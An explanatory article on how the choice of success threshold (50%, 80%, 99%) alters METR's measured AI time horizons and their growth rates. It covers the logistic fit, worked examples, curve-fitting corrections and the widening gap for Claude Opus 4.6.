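# How the Choice of Success Threshold Changes Measured AI Progress

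## What does it mean to measure an AI at a given success rate?

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, called the success threshold. Task length is measured by how long a human expert would need to do the work. The same AI has a different time horizon at each threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success. Its time horizon at 80% success was only about 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong.

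GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons describe the same model attempting the same tasks. A reader who saw only the 50% horizon would picture a system that can do work that takes a programmer much of a morning, while a reader who saw only the 80% horizon would picture one suited to short tasks. GPT-5 has since fallen well behind the leading models, but it is still a useful example because METR also described how its successes and failures are distributed across individual tasks.

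### How METR arrives at a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs much faster on graphics processors takes about eight hours. Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

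People first do the tasks while being timed. For all but the shortest tasks, METR used outside professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and it paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. David Rein, one of the METR researchers on the paper, explained in the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that some people take many times longer than others, and one slow attempt should not dominate the estimate. When nobody's time was usable, researchers estimated the length themselves.

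These conventions affect the result. METR leaves failed human attempts out of the average, although a failure is some evidence that a task is longer or harder than the successful times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the failures and found that AI time horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling time, meaning the calendar time in which the horizon doubles across successive leading models, changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. The level of a horizon is therefore much more sensitive to these choices than its trend. The people METR timed also lacked the background that someone on the project would have, so METR advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer.

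The AI attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and METR's current procedure uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, METR sets a pass mark at roughly human level, so an AI that gets most of the way to that mark still fails.

The AI now has a success rate on every task, and the rates fall unevenly as the tasks get longer. METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve to these rates (a logistic curve, whose formula is in the next section). This success curve gives a predicted success rate at each task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons come from the same runs and the same curve.

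Both horizons are estimated from a fitted curve, so both have wide error bars. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 50% horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The estimates also depend on the task suite. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated GPT-5 at 214 minutes, a 55% rise even though the model had not changed. The new suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had lengths based on timing people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

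The hours in a time horizon measure a task's difficulty by how long a person takes to do it. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can work alone for two hours, though it is commonly misread that way. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI could also run all night without that being much evidence of its horizon.

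### Why 50% is the usual threshold

Kwa and colleagues modelled their method on item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. In that theory, the natural measure of a student's ability is the difficulty of question the student has an even chance of answering correctly. The equivalent for an AI is the 50% horizon, the midpoint of the success curve. METR's fit directly estimates this midpoint and the slope, which is how steeply the curve falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon depends on both, so an error in either estimate affects it.

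In March 2026, METR (2026) refitted its data with about ten alternative curves. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Much of this difference comes from very easy tasks. AIs occasionally fail at tasks that take a person a minute or two, and the standard curve can only fit these failures by becoming flatter along its whole length. METR then altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

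The data constrain the 50% horizon better than the 80% horizon, but even the 50% estimate is imprecise. It is least precise for the strongest models, because few tasks are near the limit of their ability. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought/robustness check" and warned that it is not an independent estimate. METR publishes no 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks.

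These reasons all concern measurement and have no bearing on whether a 50% success rate is good enough for anything. In the same note, METR rejects the inference that people can hand an AI every task shorter than its 50% horizon.

### Half of the tasks, or half of the time

Suppose an AI succeeds in half of its attempts at two-hour tasks. It might always succeed on half of the tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might succeed half the time on every task. The success curve is the same in both cases because it averages over both tasks and attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) formally defines the curve as the expected result of one attempt at a task drawn from those of a given length.

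GPT-5 falls in between. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a fair coin toss, six runs on a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's success therefore depended heavily on which task it was given.

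The exact split is less reliable. The estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes comes from the original suite, where the essay *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, so each third probably contains five tasks or fewer. Running each task only a few times also makes an AI look more consistent than it is. An AI with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still succeed in six out of six runs about 53% of the time.

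Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern in a much larger dataset, METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They grouped the runs by AI and task, then measured how often every run in a group had the same outcome. This happened in 83% of groups, compared with the roughly 60% expected if task length alone determined an AI's odds of success and the runs were independent. The expected figure is that high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI.

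Differences in difficulty between tasks of equal length create a further ambiguity when the threshold is above 50%. An online reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, describes two possible meanings of an 80% horizon. It could be the task length at which an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. In that analysis, the two agree at 50% because the easy and hard tasks cancel out. They differ at 80% because an unusually easy task can raise the chance of success by at most 20 percentage points, while an unusually hard one can lower it by up to 80. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, the reanalysis gave a horizon of about 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for randomly chosen tasks, compared with METR's own figure of 15 minutes.

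METR's Thomas Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task reading, because the fit pools every run on every task of a given length. A statistician who works with METR had also built a model on the random-task reading, and for recent AIs it gave 80% horizons about twice METR's. The random-task reading matters to someone about to hand over a piece of work, so it is uncomfortable that two careful attempts to estimate it gave such different results, one below METR's published number and one above. The statistician guessed that the reanalysis had treated noise in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. That seems plausible, and it would make the very low figures too pessimistic.

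### Peak ability and reliability

Two further measures distinguish the always-or-never AI from the coin-tossing one. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal for a single attempt, and the less consistent the AI is from run to run, the more they diverge as k grows.

Three imaginary AIs each succeed in 50% of single attempts at two-hour tasks. The first always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half. The second has an even chance on every task. The third resembles GPT-5: it always succeeds on a third of the tasks, always fails on another third and, for simplicity, has an even chance on the rest. If attempts on the same task are independent, the second AI fails all three of three attempts with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. Its pass@3, the chance of at least one success in three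 attempts, is therefore 87.5%, and its pass^3, the chance that all three succeed, is 12.5%. For the GPT-5-like AI, pass@3 is one third plus 87.5% of another third, or 62.5%.

| Pattern of success | One attempt | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
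| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 62.5% | 37.5% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

All three would have the same 50% horizon, but they would be very different to work with. If the user can easily recognise a correct answer, the coin-tossing AI is nearly perfect, because the user can run it eight times and keep an attempt that worked. Otherwise, it is close to useless for anything that has to go right every time. Retrying doesn't help the always-or-never AI, but its user can learn which tasks it always gets right and rely on it for those.

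Peak ability is what an AI can do at least sometimes, and pass@k measures it. Reliability is how dependably an AI does what it can do, across repeated runs, different wordings of a request and different conditions. Pass^k covers only repeated runs, so an AI could get the same task right eight times out of eight and still fail when someone rewords the request.

An 80% horizon is not quite a measure of reliability in this sense, though people often use it as one. Kwa and colleagues took the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as a sign that models that sometimes succeed on hard tasks "cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length". That is true of a task drawn at random, but an AI that got the same result every time it tried a given task could show just as wide a gap, if the share of tasks it can do shrinks slowly as they get longer. Given how often METR's runs of the same task agree, a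 good part of the gap probably reflects which tasks an AI can do, and the rest reflects chance variation between runs.

GPT-5's 80% horizon is a little under a fifth of its 50% horizon. The significance of this gap depends on how large it is for other models and at stricter thresholds, whether it is growing as models improve, and which threshold a given decision needs. A firm that wants to stop checking an AI's work needs the AI to succeed nearly every time, while someone worried about what an AI might do unsupervised may care whether it can succeed at all.

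## How does the threshold enter the arithmetic of growth?

METR's success curve has two adjustable numbers for each AI, and between them they determine the horizon at every threshold. METR uses this formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, p is the AI's chance of success, and h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β (beta), is larger for steeper curves. The natural logarithm is written ln, and its base is e, about 2.718. When a task is exactly as long as the 50% horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half, whatever the slope.

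The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 99% means odds of 99 to 1. Rearranged, the curve becomes:

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

With a slope of 1, doubling the length of a task halves the AI's odds. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, and at 99% it equals 1/99. With a slope of 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the gap that Kwa and colleagues found in their first set of models. With a slope of 0.60, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon.

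### Level and growth rate

Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into a count of doublings:

log₂(horizon at p) = log₂ h − (1/β) × log₂(p / (1 − p))

The last term is the number of doublings by which the horizon at p lags behind the 50% horizon. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, and log₂ 4 = 2, so the lag is 2/β doublings. At 99% the lag is about 6.6/β doublings.

If the slope stays the same from one generation of models to the next, so does the lag. The 50%, 80% and 99% horizons then have the same doubling time and form parallel lines on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis. In that case, a stricter threshold lowers the estimate of what AI can do today without changing the estimate of how fast it is improving.

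If the curve gets shallower, the lag grows, and it grows 3.3 times as much at 99% as at 80%. Horizons at stricter thresholds therefore grow more slowly, while horizons at thresholds below 50%, such as 20%, grow faster than the 50% horizon. If the curve gets steeper, these effects reverse.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar speeds. On METR's curve, equal growth at two thresholds means a constant slope, and therefore equal growth at every threshold. For real AIs, this depends on whether the curve is still accurate at success rates above 80%.

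The slope is also hard to estimate. When METR compared alternative curves in March 2026, the one that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks gave every AI the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that this version beat METR's standard one on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Fitting a separate slope to each AI seems to add more noise than information. But a shared slope forces every threshold to have the same doubling time, so this version can't be used to test whether progress is slower at strict thresholds.

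### A worked example

Suppose in year 0 the leading AI has a 50% horizon of 1 hour and a slope of 0.86. In year 1 its successor has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a slope of 0.60. These numbers are invented to show the effect of a flattening curve.

The 80% horizon in year 0 is 60 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.86), or about 12 minutes. In year 1 it is 480 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.60), or about 48 minutes. The same calculation gives the other rows.

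| Success threshold | Horizon in year 0 | Horizon in year 1 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 hours | 81 hours | 4.0 |
| 50% | 1 hour | 8 hours | 3.0 |
| 80% | 12 minutes | 48 minutes | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 minutes | 12 minutes | 1.4 |
| 95% | 2.0 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.9 |
| 99% | 17 seconds | 14 seconds | −0.3 |

The lag at 80% grows from 2.3 doublings to 3.3, which cancels one of the three doublings in the 50% horizon. At 99% it grows from 7.7 to 11.0, which cancels all three and a little more. Using the same pair of curves, people could report that AI had improved eightfold in a year, improved fourfold, or got slightly worse, depending on whether they set the threshold at 50%, 80% or 99%.

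The 99% horizon in this example comes entirely from the assumed shape of the curve. Nobody has observed the AI getting worse, and the formula would produce the same horizon even if the test contained no task shorter than a minute. The two curves cross at about 30 seconds, where both predict 98.4% success. On shorter tasks, the formula predicts more failures from the newer AI only because its curve is flatter overall.

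METR notes that, with real data, an AI's 80% horizon can fall when the AI improves on tasks it can do only 20% of the time. This happens because the fitted curve has two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. A drop at a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence that an AI has become less dependable on short tasks. The raw success rates on those tasks are better evidence. Curves with a different shape, such as the survival curves METR also tried, would give different horizons at 99%.

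Slopes from different sources also may not be directly comparable. Nguyen and Fithian measure task length in base-2 logarithms, which makes every slope 0.69 times its value in METR's convention, so a slope of 0.86 becomes 0.60. Comparing the two without converting could make a single unchanged curve appear to flatten by the full amount in this example.

### Turning a gap into a delay

If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it has to double about 2.3 times (log₂ 5) to reach the 50% horizon's present level. At a doubling time of 7 months, roughly METR's long-run estimate, that takes about 16 months.

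The delay between reaching a given level at 50% and at 80% success shrinks when progress is faster. For models released since 2024, METR estimated a doubling time of 109 days on its original tasks. At that rate, the fivefold gap between the thresholds amounts to 8 months. On the enlarged suite, the estimate was 89 days, which shortens the delay to a little under 7 months. The choice between 50% and 80% may therefore change an estimate of what AI can do now by a factor of five, but shift the date it is expected to reach a given level by only a year or so.

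These calculations assume a constant slope. If the slope changes, the delay depends on the doubling time of the stricter horizon, because that horizon still has to reach the target length. In the worked example, the 80% horizon doubles every 6 months, so it needs 14 months from year 0 to reach one hour. Using the 50% horizon's doubling time of 4 months would suggest a delay of only 9 months. By year 1 the gap has grown to tenfold, and at the same pace the 80% horizon would need a further 20 months to reach eight hours.

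The delays are much longer at 99%. With a slope of 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 210 times shorter than the 50% horizon, a gap of 7.7 doublings. This is a delay of four and a half years at a 7-month doubling time, or a little over two years at 3.6 months. Both estimates rely on the part of the curve with the least evidence.

### Success rates and failure rates

Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% halves the failures, from two in a hundred to one, and doubles the average number of tasks between failures from 50 to 100. A rise from 50% to 51% is also one percentage point, but it removes only a fiftieth of the failures. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.86, an AI's 50% horizon must grow 2.3-fold to raise its success rate from 98% to 99%, but only 5% to raise it from 50% to 51%.

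The choice of scale can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose an AI's 50% horizon starts at one hour and doubles six times, with the slope constant at 0.86. Its success rate on one-hour tasks rises from 50% to 64%, 77%, 86%, 92%, 95% and 97%. The gains shrink from 14 points to 2, so a chart of success rates appears to level off, while a chart of the 50% horizon shows constant exponential growth. The failure rate falls by 29% in the first doubling and by 44% in the last.

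Which scale matters depends on the consequences of a failure. If each failure costs $100 and has no other consequences, raising accuracy by one percentage point saves $1 per task, whether accuracy starts at 50% or 98%. But if someone has to step in whenever the AI fails, halving the failures seems to let that person supervise twice as many tasks. METR doubts the gain would be that large, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take more work to fix.

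### Does AI capability have a natural scale?

Success rates, failure rates and horizons give different pictures of the same progress, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of them shows how much more capable an AI has become. Saying that progress is speeding up, or that one model was a bigger leap than another, requires an interval scale, on which one unit always represents the same amount, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. According to Lewis, AI capability has no such scale, and the available measures can do little more than rank models.

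The argument is that a score measures what people care about only if it reflects the skill being tested and that skill reflects capability more broadly. Scores can still rank correctly when both links are loose. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be silly to call them 50% better. The same gain can also matter much more in some uses than in others. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that counts, while an AI that makes scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if it rarely succeeded.

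The exponential growth in time horizons may reflect how people do tasks as much as how AI improves, even though hours are real units with a true zero. Lewis points out that METR's 50% horizon is close to an exponential function of the plain share of tasks solved, with each doubling worth about six percentage points. Steady gains in the share solved therefore appear as exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis attributes this to the time people need, which rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Research on human response times supports this explanation, since differences in ability tend to multiply the time a person takes.

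Lewis then considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had one of 293. The upgrade added 426 minutes, so it would be a greater advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. The result also depends on the threshold, because on the 80% horizon the upgrade was only 40% as large as all the progress before it.

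This is a good argument against treating minutes as units of capability, but a much weaker one against counting doublings. The 50% horizon grew by 1.3 doublings in the upgrade, compared with about 13 between GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with a horizon of about two seconds, and Opus 4.5. The upgrade was therefore a tenth of the earlier progress in doublings, which is not absurd. Saying that horizons double every seven months also doesn't imply anything about how much capability a doubling represents.

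Nguyen and Fithian provide the best test of whether doublings are a consistent unit. They estimated each task's difficulty for AIs from the pattern of successes and failures, then compared it with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

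Lewis is right that equal multiples can represent unequal gains. The flat stretch also complicates comparisons between thresholds. As AIs improve, the 50% horizon should rise quickly through it before the 80% horizon does, so the two could grow at different speeds for a while even if the slope doesn't change. Outside that stretch, the logarithm of human time works reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of AI ability, after rescaling, were almost identical to METR's horizons on a logarithmic chart. A doubling in METR's published figures is therefore a more consistent unit of ability than Lewis's argument might suggest, but only of ability at METR's tasks, which is far from capability in general.

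Those ability estimates rest on an assumed curve, as does the capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how the index combines many benchmarks using the same S-shaped curve as METR. Lewis objects that this curve determines the size of every interval, and that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits Epoch's data about equally well. The choice of curve makes little difference in the middle of the range but matters much more near the top. The S-shaped curve makes the step from 98% to 99% nearly 18 times as large as the step from 50% to 51%, while the straight line makes them equal. Lewis's objection is therefore strongest at strict thresholds, where a claim about how much an AI has improved depends most on the assumed curve.

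Lewis also questions the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks, up to 30 seconds long, with a separate set that starts at about a minute. Scores began to rise faster around the point where models moved from the first set to the second. If the longer tasks separate weak models from strong ones more sharply, steady progress would look like acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian's model can't rule this out, because it assumes all tasks separate models equally sharply. But when Kwa and colleagues left out the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was only about 20% faster than the overall trend since 2019, which suggests combining the two sets explains at most a modest part of the acceleration.

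Lewis concludes that economic measures are the least bad option, because the price people will pay for a better model at least shows what it is worth to them. Some claims about progress, however, need no scale of capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studies growth that would pass every finite level before a certain date. Stretching or compressing the scale can turn an exponential curve into a straight line, but it can't change that date unless the new scale has a ceiling.

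The delay between thresholds has the same advantage. Because it is the number of months between the first AI to succeed at half of one-hour tasks and the first to succeed at 80% of them, it is the same whether capability is measured in hours, doublings or benchmark points.

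## Have the 50% and 80% horizons grown at the same speed?

The 50% and 80% horizons appeared to grow at the same speed for models released up to 2025. Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons and had risen along a similar trend. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, though in August 2026 it still described the two trends as "very similar". Some of the widening in the gap came from how METR fitted its curves, and some was probably real, but there is too little data to tell how much.

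### The published figures

The gap in this table is the 50% horizon divided by the 80% horizon.

| Model | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original | 56 min | 15 min | about 4 |
| o3 | Original | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Original | 1 h 26 min | 20 min | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Enlarged, corrected fit | 4 h 53 min | about 50 min | about 6 |
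| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | Enlarged | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, later estimate | Enlarged, corrected fit | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

Two of the 80% figures are calculated. The one for Opus 4.5 comes from Lewis's comparison of the two Opus models, and the later one for Opus 4.6 comes from percentages in a note METR published in March 2026. Because each row uses a single suite and fit, the gaps are easier to compare than the horizons.

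GPT-5 raised the records for the 50% and 80% horizons by the same proportion, 25%. Before its release, the leading model depended on the threshold. xAI's Grok 4 held the 50% record, at 1 hour 50 minutes. OpenAI's o3, which was several months older than Grok 4, shared the 80% record with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 20 minutes, according to tdo.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons rose slowly from a factor of about four to about six before Opus 4.6 appeared, but that could easily be noise. METR puts the usual error in a horizon at a factor of about two in each direction. Errors in comparisons between models are a bit smaller, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but a change from four to six is still too small to be good evidence that the gap grew.

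Another weakness of the early 80% figures is that they all lie between 15 and 25 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs. The rise in the 80% horizon during 2025 may therefore exaggerate how much AIs improved at that threshold, while the 50% horizons of the same models were already above that range.

### Growth at 50% success

METR's January 2026 revision gave doubling times only for the 50% horizon. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the enlarged suite. To extend the trend back to 2019, it combined the new estimates with the original ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which would have needed a different setup to re-estimate. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR published them.

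| Models included | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using original estimates for the oldest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks made growth since 2023 look about 20% faster, although the AIs were mostly the same. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%, so the trend became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. If changing the tasks can shift a doubling time by this much, a difference of similar size between the 50% and 80% trends would be hard to interpret.

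The starting date matters even more than the suite. A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6 times a year, while 89 days means about 17 times. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth paths to the data and found that they matched it equally well, so the data don't establish that growth is accelerating. On a steady exponential path, the 50% horizon reaches 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033, whereas on an accelerating one it could get there as early as mid-2028. Anyone comparing the two thresholds therefore has to use the same models and the same period for both.

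### Opus 4.6 and the wider gap

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes. A correction to the fit soon changed these to about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes. On the corrected figures, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by 1.3 doublings at 50% but only half a doubling at 80%.

The difference also appears over a longer period. In the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 13-fold and the 80% horizon nearly fivefold. Taken at face value, the 50% horizon doubled in slightly less than three and a half months, much faster than the old seven-month trend, while the 80% horizon doubled in about five months, only somewhat faster than that trend. The comparison is rough because it uses only two models, measured on different suites.

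In the comments on *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January revision, one reader soon pointed out that the two horizons had historically "moved in lockstep" and asked what was going on. Another suggested that other recent models showed the same pattern.

The 50% estimate of 12 hours was very uncertain, however, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, took the improvement seriously but did not take the estimate literally. In January, Cotra had made a median forecast of a 24-hour 50% horizon for the end of 2026, and by early March that already looked much too low.

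Results on the longest tasks suggest why Opus 4.6 did so well at the lower threshold. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. An occasional success on a 12-hour task helps raise the 50% horizon but does much less to show that the AI can complete one-hour tasks four times out of five.

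A few tasks had a large effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. It fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the 34 of its 228 tasks that are public, while the horizons of most other models changed by only 5 to 10%. Almost all of the drop came from the five tasks in RE-Bench, which are machine-learning research problems where the AI has to optimise something, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.5 had success rates between 0% and 50% on four of these tasks, and Opus 4.6 raised them to between 86% and 100%.

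The pattern more likely shows that four tasks can move a horizon by several hours than that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. METR also notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimisation problems in general. Leaving out the public tasks also lowers the 80% horizon, to about 51 minutes, so the ratio between the two horizons only falls from ten to a little over eight.

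### A mistake in the fit

In early March 2026, METR found that its code had been making every success curve slightly too flat. The code should have chosen the 50% horizon and slope that best matched an AI's results, but it also added a penalty that grew with the square of the slope, which pulled every slope towards zero. Statisticians use this technique, called regularization, to keep estimates from becoming extreme.

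A flatter curve lowers the 80% horizon of nearly every model. It tends to lower the 50% horizon of weak models and raise that of strong ones. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. For Opus 4.6, it reduced the gap between the two horizons from 14 to 10.

The correction doesn't explain why the gap was wider than before. According to METR, it raised the 80% horizons of earlier models by more than those of recent ones, so the earlier gaps must have shrunk too. The 80% trend now also starts from a higher level, which makes its growth look slower.

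### Failures on easy tasks

Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten METR's curve so much because the fitting method applies a large penalty when the curve predicts near-certain success and the model fails. The penalty for a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000 is three times the penalty for one with a predicted probability of 1 in 10.

When METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success and left the model's results on longer tasks unchanged, the gap shrank from ten to less than four and a half, which is within the range of the 2025 models.

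This is strong evidence that the published gap misdescribes how quickly Opus 4.6 gets worse between one-hour and twelve-hour tasks, but weaker evidence that the gap never widened. The failures on short tasks really happened, and they would matter to someone who gives an AI many small jobs. The same edit also can't be applied fairly to a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its 80% horizon was 15 minutes, so the edit would erase failures on tasks near the limit of what it could do reliably.

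METR also tried a milder remedy, capping the curve's predicted success rate at 99.5% so that an occasional failure on a trivial task would affect the fit less. This only reduced the gap for Opus 4.6 from ten to about nine. A curve from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, left the gap at ten.

### Errors in task lengths

The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Averaging four successful attempts reduces that factor to about 1.6. When no human time was usable, a researcher estimated the length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of four. Most tasks of eight hours or more have lengths estimated this way.

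Errors of this kind make an AI's success rate seem to fall more gradually with task length than it does. Suppose an AI can do nearly all tasks up to four hours long and almost none beyond that. If some six-hour tasks are recorded as two-hour tasks, the AI seems to fail at short tasks. If some three-hour tasks are recorded as ten-hour tasks, it seems to succeed at long ones. The 80% horizon then comes out too low, and for a model near the top of the suite, the 50% horizon comes out too high.

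METR tried to correct for the errors in task lengths with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". It added further errors to the task lengths, refitted the curves on 200 altered datasets at each level of added error, and measured how the horizons changed. It then extended that pattern backwards to estimate what the horizons would be with no errors. The table shows the gap for Opus 4.6 before and after this correction, calculated from METR's results.

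| Curve | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 10 | 6.0 |
| Success capped at 99.5% | 9 | 5.0 |
| Survival curve | 10 | 5.5 |
| Same slope for every AI | 5 | 5.2 |

Once the task lengths are corrected, the gaps are all close to the fivefold gap of March 2025. On the private tasks alone, they range from 4.4 to 5.3. Before the correction, the curves disagreed by a factor of two.

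The same correction applies to older models, though. METR found that errors in task length had made 80% horizons too low for all models, but had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. It roughly estimates that 80% horizons should be about 20% higher. This correction reduces GPT-5's gap from 5.5 to 4.6. On the standard curve, the gap therefore widened from 4.6 to 6.0 between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, rather than from 5.5 to 10. Measured in doublings, errors in task length account for a little over half of the widening.

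The other half is well within the uncertainty. When METR added as much error as it thinks the data already contain, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. METR could not rule out that removing the existing error would reduce the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through to the AI horizons and found that it widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error would matter far more. If the people METR timed were consistently faster or slower than the experts they represent, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would stay the same, because both would shift equally. But an error that varied with task length would change that ratio. For example, METR might have given its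 harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### What a shared slope can and cannot show

A single slope shared by all AIs predicts results on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each AI, whereas separate slopes should predict better if newer AIs really do have flatter success curves. METR also tried pulling each AI's slope part of the way towards the average, and predictions kept improving the harder it pulled, until all the slopes were the same. This is more informative than comparing only the two extremes because, if the slopes differed by enough to matter, some partial adjustment should have worked best. It would have kept some of the real differences while removing some of the noise.

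Nguyen and Fithian checked the 80% horizon directly with a score that penalises a prediction by 0.8 points when the AI fails at a task shorter than the predicted horizon, and by 0.2 points when it succeeds at a longer one. The two penalties balance at the length where the AI succeeds 80% of the time, so the best prediction is the true 80% horizon. The shared slope did better on this score under all three of their task weightings. Separate slopes did better on only one measure, which tested the 50% horizon.

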